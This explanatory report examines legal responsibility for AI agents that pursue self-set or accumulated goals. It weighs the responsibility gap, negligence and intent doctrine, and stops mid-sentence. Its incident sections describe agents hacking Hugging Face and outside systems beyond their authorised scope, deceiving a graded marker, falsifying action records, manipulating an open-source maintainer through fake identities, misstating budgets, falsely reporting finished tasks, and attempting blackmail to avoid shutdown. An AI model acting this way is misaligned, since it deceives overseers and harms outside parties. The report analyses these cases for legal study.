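# Legal responsibility for AI agents that set their own goals or pursue goals across many sessions

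## What does it mean for an agent to set its own goals or build on them over time?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. These tools are ordinary software, such as a browser, an e-mail account or a company's ordering system. Businesses already give agents work that affects other people's money. For example, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) reports that Pactum sells agents that handle large numbers of supplier negotiations for Walmart.

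When an agent's work goes wrong, someone may have to pay for the damage, honour an unwanted contract or face a penalty. Lawyers usually identify that person by looking for whoever decided on the act. This is harder when an agent adopts an aim that nobody gave it, or when it has worked towards an aim for months, building on its own notes, so that a harmful act results from hundreds of small steps.

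Lawyers used the word "agent" long before engineers did, and they define it more narrowly. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent also serves another party's objectives, but as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, the technical definition does not require it to be a legal person or to have legal authority to act. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the *Restatement* limits this view with the words "at present", and that scholars still disagree about it. For now, the usual starting point in the United States is that an AI agent is something a person uses, however much it does on its own.

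### From an instruction to an action

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Software around the model, called scaffolding, acts on some of that text. When the model writes a request to search a website or send a payment, the scaffolding carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model writes the next step. Kolt sorts what the scaffolding supplies into planning, memory and tool use. An agent asked to arrange a holiday abroad would have to compare destinations, choose one that suits the budget, book flights and a room, and sort out the visa. Each of these is a subgoal, which the agent adopts as a step towards the goal it was given.

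Trumpler and colleagues break this process into interpreting the goal, dividing it into subgoals, turning each subgoal into tasks, and carrying out the tasks. On their five-level scale, the least autonomous agents only carry out tasks that people have designed. At the second level the agent also forms the tasks, at the third it also divides up the goal, and at the top two it also interprets the goal. The human still owns the goal at every level, so an agent can make very consequential choices without a goal of its own, just by working out what somebody else's goal requires.

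They also distinguish authority, which is the decisions an agent has permission to make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that is allowed to place only small orders, but does so unsupervised, has little authority and a good deal of autonomy.

The vaguer an instruction is, the more an agent has to interpret. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it may hand part of the job to other agents. Most people giving this instruction would assume some limits. But people who write objectives tend to leave out things they care about, and a capable system may sacrifice those things to reach the target.

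### What carries over from one session to the next

A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, only what the agent or its software has saved carries over, because language models are stateless, meaning they do not themselves retain what happened in earlier runs. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory techniques, attributes the development of separate memory modules to this limitation. Persistent memory consists of stored notes, files or settings that the agent reads again in later sessions. Much of it is plain prose. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe typical memories as separate inferences about the user, which the agent reads as context for later requests. In their hypothetical example, an assistant notices that its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a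 table whenever the calendar looks full, though the user is trying to drink less.

An agent can keep more than notes about the user. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also includes lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, stored logins, and triggers, which are saved conditions or schedules that start the agent working without a fresh request. The paper treats an agent as always-on if saved material can shape its later actions. An agent that runs once a day and reads its saved files therefore qualifies, while one that runs around the clock but wipes everything between requests does not.

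These records let an agent keep pursuing a standing goal, which is a goal given once and left in force without an end date. A trigger starts a session, and the agent reads the goal and the list of open tasks, does some work, saves the results and stops. Cumulative goal execution is the pursuit of a goal over many such sessions, each building on the results and memory of earlier ones. Some standing goals also have no natural finish. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a goal as a property of the agent's behaviour that it must achieve or maintain, and gives the example of a self-driving car that heads for a destination while continuously respecting safety constraints. A goal to maintain something, such as safety, is never completed, so there is no obvious moment for a person to review it.

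Saved material can also remain in use after the reasons for saving it no longer apply. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored login may keep working long after the user meant it to expire, and that a summary written months ago may override newer evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. Researchers have studied how agents retrieve saved material more than what permits that material to influence an action. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with the first topic and only 72 with the second, even though Ding and colleagues had searched specifically for work on control and permissions.

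### Four origins of a goal

An agent's goals can be classified by where they came from. An instructed goal is one a person stated. A derived goal is a subgoal the agent adopts because it serves an instructed one. An accumulated goal emerges from many instructions combined with whatever the agent has saved, though no single instruction states it. A self-set goal is one that no person gave the agent and that its instructions do not clearly imply.

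Goals that accumulate over time are the least familiar kind, and there is some experimental evidence for how they form. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. They built 350 simulated conversations, of which 70 were ordinary exchanges of 24 turns each and 280 were versions of the same exchanges with one planted instruction. They then scored how far the agent had changed its own files towards asking for less confirmation, using tools more widely or acting with fewer checks. Across four language models, average scores ran from 3.9 to 6.7 for the ordinary conversations and from 3.7 to 7.1 for the planted versions, so everyday chat shifted the files about as much as a deliberate attack did. A language model wrote the conversations, and the score measures what the agent saved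 rather than any resulting harm, but tests that started from real users' interactions also showed the effect. Ding and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns a shopper likes fast checkout and, over many sessions, comes to buy without asking.

*From Storage to Experience* says that memory helps keep agents to their purpose, because a written statement of the main goal corrects a tendency to pursue whatever looks best at the moment. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the opposite effect, goal drift, in which biases that build up in memory move an agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on what the agent saves and whether anybody checks it.

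The borders between the grades are blurred, especially between derived and self-set goals. Almost any aim can look like a step towards something as broad as "increase profits", so the distinction depends heavily on the word "clearly" in the definition of a self-set goal. Training blurs the distinction further. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's final objectives come from a mixture of training, developers' and users' prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. They mention experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, an aim that is hard to find in anyone's instructions.

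Official definitions allow for this. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quote the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, which covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, developers encode explicit objectives directly, while implicit ones emerge from the system's behaviour, its training data or its surroundings. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, maintains that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who began its development, but accepts that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives. That is compatible with what Arbel and his co-authors argue, because an objective can trace back to a person who neither chose it nor could have expected it.

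The origin of a goal also does not settle who is in charge. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes classifying agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that this person can revoke. On this view, an agent whose goals all came from outside is still autonomous if nobody holds such a mandate any longer. Ferreira's theory concerns design, not existing law, but its warning also applies to legal responsibility. Calling a goal self-set does not release the person the agent was acting for.

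Words like "goal" and "decide" describe patterns in what the software does, and don't imply that an agent is conscious or wants anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says the pressing question is whether it is useful to treat an AI as if it had goals, leaving aside whether it "truly" has them. Lawyers have long taken a similar approach to people. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts don't simply report a person's inner state when they find intent, but infer it from conduct, and sometimes assign it by rule, to allocate blame and manage risk.

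### Who may answer, and for what

Three parties come up repeatedly. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to use, often for its customers. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its tasks, and may also be the deployer. Control can be split between them. In Ferreira's example, a vendor runs an agent for a customer. The customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act, while the vendor can switch it off. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the deploying organisation should be held responsible, but leaves the question open. Some writers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

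To decide legal responsibility, courts ask separately whose act it was, whether there was fault, whether the conduct caused the harm, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Treating an act as that of a particular person or company is called attribution, and it is routine for companies, which can act only through others. In a claim for damages, fault often means carelessness, while most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Some rules impose strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness or a guilty state of mind. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm.

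Causing harm is different from being liable for it. A driver who blacks out without warning may cause a crash and owe nothing, because the driver was not at fault. An employer in an office miles away may owe damages for a delivery driver's carelessness. A 2025 California statute depends on the same distinction. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the blame.

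### The purchasing case

In this invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to do its purchasing, and the agent runs 500 sessions in six months. The wholesaler tells the agent in January to keep costs down and in March never to run out of stock. In May the wholesaler gives it access to e-mail and a set of stored logins. In July the agent decides to learn a rival's prices, uses an old login to enter a supplier's system, and signs a two-year supply contract. The supplier loses $80,000. Nobody asked the agent to enter the system or sign the contract.

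The wholesaler is both deployer and user, and the company that built the agent is the developer. The January and March instructions each set a standing, instructed goal. A two-year contract looks like an accumulated goal because it promises both steady prices and steady stock, though one could also derive it from the March instruction alone. Learning the rival's prices is the best candidate for a self-set goal, but the wholesaler's opponents could call it a step towards keeping costs down. The wholesaler could reply that no sensible buyer would read the instruction that way. Using the old login was a means of learning those prices, and it was possible only because the login still worked after it was no longer needed.

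The agent would not have acted as it did in July without the developer's product, the wholesaler's two instructions and the access the wholesaler granted in May. The supplier also contributed, because its system still accepted the old login. But no person chose either of the agent's acts, and the human choices that came closest, in January, March and May, each looked like ordinary business at the time.

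## What have agents been seen to do without being told?

In various settings, agents have already done most of what the purchasing agent does in July. They have used logins that nobody meant them to have, entered other organisations' computers, and agreed contract terms that no person suggested. But nearly all the evidence comes from tests, which lasted hours, days or at most two weeks, while the purchasing agent works for six months.

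It matters legally whether each harmful aim was instructed, derived, accumulated or self-set. People who investigate these incidents mostly want to know how dangerous a model is, so they seldom sort aims this way, and several cases could fit more than one category.

### Sticking to a goal

Gervais and Nay tested whether agents behave in the ways that lead courts to infer intent in people. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web service that checks who is logging in. It faced obstacles such as missing software, files it had no permission to change, and settings that became corrupted halfway through the job. The order and severity of these failures varied randomly across 50 trials.

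The agent did not switch to a different objective in any of the 50 runs. Some runs ended without a working service, but in those the agent named the obstacle and stopped instead of substituting something easier. It rarely repeated a command that had just failed. The runs with every kind of failure at once had the highest completion rate. Gervais and Nay suggest that small repairs were hopeless in those runs, so the agent dropped its first approach altogether, for example by changing programming language.

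Gervais and Nay call this a persistence signal. Criminal courts treat a person as acting on purpose if they keep working towards the same end and adapt when something blocks the way, and Gervais and Nay use this parallel to support a legal test for when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. But the agent in the experiment kept a goal it was given at the start; it didn't set one. If anything, a switching rate of zero is evidence against the idea that agents switch to goals of their own, at least during one short technical job with an obvious finish. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an instruction like "keep costs down" over 500 sessions.

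There are also two reasons for someone else to repeat the work. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with minimal human steering. Nay heads a company that sells legal infrastructure for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.

### Tactics that nobody specified

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down and the terms flexible, and to obtain the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect the seller's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a model contract or a negotiating manual. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the exchanges allowed. The agreements included terms that were in neither agent's instructions.

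The agents also cited budget ceilings that did not exist and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that such misrepresentation is a predictable by-product of letting an agent work out its own strategy.

In this experiment, the harmful part was a means to an instructed goal. A human buyer told to get the price down might well bluff about the budget too, and few people would call the bluff a separate goal. So this experiment, like the first, provides little evidence about self-set goals. It does show how much an agent can do without being told while pursuing a goal, including making false statements that a company might be held responsible for. No real party relied on these statements, since both negotiators were AI agents in a simulation.

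### When a test reached real people

In July 2026 an agent went much further in its deception, and deceived people who had nothing to do with its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

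AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent.

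That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also contacted real people directly, and some of its messages contained harmful files. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

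Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says it did so to complete the exercise, which makes the attack on the project a subgoal. But the exercise did not clearly imply an attack on strangers, so the attack also fits the definition of a self-set goal. An aim can serve an instruction even if no sensible reader would find that aim in it. The attack is a better example of this than the bluffing in the negotiations because it involved people who had no part in the task.

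The way AISI set up the exercise partly explains what the agents did. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed those instructions. But the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

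Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies of the original. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore looks at least partly like an excuse, and the researchers advise evaluators to take such conduct seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) now counts alignment failures, meaning failures to act reliably as intended and within set limits, among the causes of the incident.

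Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Since the tests were hacking exercises, the aim of breaking in presumably came from the exercises themselves, and the error led the models to pursue it against real targets.

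### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident on record also began as a test. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting one specified flaw in a target program. Its instructions made clear that it should use only that flaw and that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve that way, which nobody had intended.

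Days later, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what led to the break-in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from another research group to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. The three investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

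OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Many agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages through an internal service that supplied their software. On 8 July one agent asked for help there, starting what became the main message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part.

Within hours the agents on the board worked out how to produce the secret data without using the flaw. They didn't submit it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated marker would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. They organised a search for ways to deceive this marker. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their answers.

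The agents needed to know how it worked in order to deceive it, and some of them thought that Hugging Face might hold clues. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and by afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. They reached private database records and private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest.

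Each step in this sequence served the one before it, and the first was an instruction from OpenAI. In that sense the break-in was a subgoal of a subgoal. But the instructions had ruled out the first departure. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into a program by one route, and many of them tried instead to be marked as having done so. No person gave them that aim, and training is a likely source. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, in which a model pursues the score and neglects the task, as a common problem in training and evaluations. One of the report's lessons for alignment is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

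The agents' written reasoning fits this account. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the marker or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
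| To see what might turn up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the order of the first few reasons matches METR's other evidence.

The agents understood their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, and a few others that held back from particular steps. In one such case, an agent asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of some private data, and another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the records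 found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### Aims that came from other agents

Some of what agents did on the message board is hard to trace to any task OpenAI had set. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own results. Some agreed to experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, so that others might learn about the marker. METR describes agents that had the job of recruiting volunteers for these experiments and put considerable pressure on those that hesitated.

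This is the strongest candidate in the evidence for a self-set goal, because an agent that gives up its own exercise to help others is no longer working towards the goal it was given. But the inclination to help may have come from OpenAI's training, since one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Another possible explanation is that many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer improperly, so they saw little to lose by helping.

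A quarter of the agents in METR's sample joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them to it. One agent was a main coordinator of the cheating and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. METR says the agents may have taken these requests for instructions. If so, one agent can give another an aim that no person stated, and anyone looking for the human behind an assignment may have to trace it through several agents to an exercise in which no person asked for anything like it.

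The board also worked as a shared memory, since an agent's results stayed there for later agents after its run ended. The agent that started the board had a limited computing allowance left. When a newcomer arrived with the same exercise and a much larger allowance, the first agent handed over a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of other agents. This resembles cumulative goal execution, except that successive agents carried the work forward, whereas in the purchasing case one agent does so over many sessions.

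Stored messages made the July agents far more effective, but the tendency to cheat and to cooperate in cheating came back without them. On 4 July, heavy traffic from earlier agents made the software service fail. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of its evaluations and, on 6 July, replaced the service with a fresh copy, which it says erased all the messages left there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within a day new agents were leaving one another messages again. OpenAI has also said agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May.

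Some agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All the alterations it spotted were small trials, and when the agents gave a reason, it was to mislead the automated grader, not people. A court may give the reason less weight than the result, because an investigator would use the same records to find out what an agent had done.

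METR acknowledges weaknesses in its inquiry. The records were so long that METR used AI agents to do most of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, but METR says the report marks any removals that were important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation. These weaknesses make the detailed claims about those agents' motives less certain, but they cast little doubt on the sequence of events.

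### How often does it happen?

How often agents misbehave depends heavily on the circumstances. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the main message board. Among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. AISI's tests produced misconduct in about 8% of runs, nearly all of it from one model. Both organisations were running hacking exercises, some of them impossible or seemingly so, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. An ordinary business would rarely combine those conditions, though it might well give an agent a target it can't meet by proper means.

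In the largest search for similar cases, Anthropic checked about 481 million records for signs of internet access after finding the four incidents with Claude models. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records that this first stage picked out, and the company found nothing else as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because the records Anthropic lists came largely from its own tests and training and are weak evidence of what agents do for customers. The search would also probably miss an agent that did damage inside systems it was allowed to use, because it looked first for signs of internet access. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents because it did not include the relevant records.

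### Agents left running for longer

The studies of persistent memory give a quite different impression. For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers ran six agents around the clock on OpenClaw, the personal-agent software that Xu and colleagues also tested. The agents had e-mail accounts, lasting memory, and permission to rewrite their own operating instructions. By default, the software prompted them every half hour to check whether anything needed doing, and it could also start jobs at set times. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

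To the researchers' surprise, the agents hardly ever gave themselves a list of steps and worked through it unprompted, though they could have. They usually came back to their owners for detailed instructions, and one did this even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may have been partly responsible, but the researchers saw no change after they repaired it. The underlying models date from early 2026, and newer ones may show more initiative. Still, the result suggests that memory and a timetable are not enough to make an agent set its own goals. The agents in the July incidents had much less time, but they had a hard task and a score to reach.

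People set off much of the harm that the OpenClaw agents caused. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. In one case, the problem was the method the agent itself chose. It had no tool for deleting an e-mail, so it disabled its entire e-mail program to keep something confidential, without properly checking that the information was gone. Several agents also reported that they had finished jobs when they had not. A false report could do more damage if an agent has persistent memory, because the agent may treat the report as true in later sessions.

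None of these harms needed months to develop, and evidence of slow accumulation is hard to find. Xu and colleagues' simulated chats come closest, but show changes only in an agent's saved files. On the message board, work built up over several days and across many agents. On a smaller scale, AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the purchasing case, the use of an old login to enter a supplier's system closely resembles the July incidents, where agents took extreme steps towards goals that people had set. The two-year contract has a counterpart in the simulated negotiations. Much less evidence shows how six months of instructions, access and saved notes would combine into a single harmful act.

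## Does a self-set goal leave nobody responsible?

No person told the purchasing agent to learn a rival's prices or to enter a supplier's system. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes a well-known argument that in such cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. The paper dealt with machines that learn, and it appeared long before anyone built agents around language models.

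Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In both cases, responsibility goes to whoever had control. A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour the machine has not yet learned.

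In one of Matthias's hypothetical examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

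Applied to a self-set goal, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody controlled the agent's choice of goal, and nobody knew of it.
3. The agent itself cannot answer.
4. So nobody answers.

Matthias wrote only about human responsibility and left the third step unstated. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises describe moral blame much better than legal liability.

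### Liability without control or knowledge

Matthias considers a person responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or if they rightly attract reactions such as resentment and praise. Responsibility in this sense does seem to require control and knowledge. It would be unfair to resent the wholesaler's managers for deciding to break into a supplier's system, because they made no such decision. But to reach a conclusion about liability, Matthias needs to treat moral and legal responsibility together, which he says in a footnote he will mostly do.

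Much of private law is about who bears a loss, and courts can decide that without finding that the person who pays controlled or knew of the act. Gervais and Nay give the example of animals. The keeper of a wild animal, or of any animal known to be abnormally dangerous, is strictly liable for the harm it does, even though the keeper did not choose that harm.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms in English law. According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. A hospital can be liable in this way because it cannot delegate certain duties it owes its patients.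 The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

Matthias knew that the law might produce such results. He notes that the lift case depends on each country's product liability rules, and that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. He objects that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. This is a strong objection to punishing the wholesaler but a weaker one to making it pay, because a business that profits from an agent's work can insure against the agent's mistakes.

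Liability without fault is still the exception, however, so a claimant usually has to show that somebody did something wrong. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that people who develop or run AI systems will generally not be liable to someone they have no contract with, unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault.

### What people did control

Nobody controlled the agent's choice of goal in July, but the wrong may lie in an earlier decision. The wholesaler decided to use the agent, what to tell it and what access to give it. The wholesaler could also have required a person to approve long contracts, or deleted logins that were no longer needed. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the UKJT's statement, told the *Law Gazette* that in the real world there is a user who decided to deploy the AI, and that in most real examples the use of AI, or the decision not to use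 it, causes the harm.

Matthias considers a version of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The wholesaler, however, could have chosen something between an unrestricted agent and no agent at all, though for some tasks there may be no safer system.

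Changes in the technology have also given people back some control. Matthias contrasts older programs, whose stored rules an engineer could read and correct, with neural networks, which store what they learn as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Today's agents run on neural networks, but much of what they pick up between sessions is readable text. The wholesaler could have read its agent's files in June, though they might not have shown what the model would do in July, and few firms would read the notes from hundreds of sessions. Still, a business that could have read the files and didn't is in a weaker position than the owner of Matthias's lift.

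A negligence claim also does not require knowledge of the particular goal, as an example in the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) shows. The Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot's makers designed it to avoid hurting people and tested it thoroughly, and nobody can find out what went wrong. The robot may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have determined that the home would be cleaner if the infant could not dirty it, which would be close to a self-set goal.

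If the makers argue that the injury was unforeseeable, a claimant in negligence does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. It is enough that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. The Commission also sees a danger in this reasoning, because if people should always expect surprises from autonomous systems, every harm those systems cause might count as foreseeable. But even if the injury was foreseeable, the makers were not negligent if they took all reasonable precautions, so the infant's family might recover nothing.

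### Could the agent answer?

An AI system cannot currently be held legally responsible, because it has no legal personality and so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Some writers think an AI could never be responsible, because it lacks consciousness, free will or some other quality that responsibility requires. Waltermann (2021) disputes this in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, arguing that people make the law and can attach legal responsibility to an entity whether or not philosophers would call it a real agent.

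A more cautious opponent might say that lawmakers could do this but should not, because the law ought to follow the difference between real agents and mere things. Waltermann answers that there is no "real" agency for the law to follow. People perceive themselves and each other as agents, but in Waltermann's view that perception does not settle how the law should assign responsibility. Another worry is that people would avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, but Waltermann replies that the law could hold both the machine and the people or companies behind it responsible.

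The claim about what is possible is hard to deny, since companies are already legal persons and have no minds. So the third premise is true only as a description of current law. But this doesn't help the supplier now, and a judgment against an agent with no money would be worth little. Waltermann also does not deny that there is a gap. In German law, for example, if a software agent breaks a contract and its operator can show that the operator violated none of its own obligations, the other party bears the loss.

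Legal personality might not solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always operated through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role. If Rajagopalan is right, the difficulty is finding that human, which legal status alone would not do.

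### Judging people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape liability by using AI. Today's systems do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might not cover their actions. Ayres and Balkin propose focusing on the people who design and use these systems, and judging them by objective standards, meaning by what a reasonable person would have done rather than by what they actually thought.

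They propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used it took reasonable care. If a human doing the same job would have to meet a higher standard, as someone entrusted with a client's affairs often does, the business using the AI should have to meet it too. In general, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI.

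To apply this test to the purchasing case, suppose a human buyer had used the old login. The supplier could argue that the wholesaler had supervised the buyer badly. It might also argue that the wholesaler was vicariously liable, meaning liable for its employee's wrong even if it had done nothing wrong itself. English law may not allow the second argument when the buyer is software. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UKJT considers that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system because it is not a legal person. The supplier could then have a weaker claim only because the wholesaler had used an AI agent, which is the result Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

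They defend objective standards by arguing that the law looks into people's actual states of mind mainly to protect human liberty, which an AI program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant understood that the messages put others in fear, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution.

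But a person, not the program, pays damages or goes to prison. Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness to the people behind an AI, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose if a human had done the same thing. That modestly extends negligence in claims for damages, but in criminal law it would punish people for carelessness where the law now requires a guilty mind. It would therefore close the responsibility gap only by changing what counts as an offence.

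### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of writers who hold that responsibility must always lead back to a human because AI systems have no minds. Both pairs, however, want courts to ascribe intentions and want humans to answer, though Gervais and Nay put more weight on what intent is for.

In contract law, intent determines which promises are binding. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. In criminal law, intent distinguishes degrees of blame, and courts can convict a company by adding together what several employees knew. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, a person who knows that harm is substantially certain is treated as intending it and may face heavier liability.

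Since courts already construct intent in these ways, Gervais and Nay argue, they can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether it has a mind. The consequences fall on the people behind it. This is meant to remove an excuse. If an agent's conduct has no legal significance, the developer, the deployer and the user can each blame the agent's autonomy. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional:

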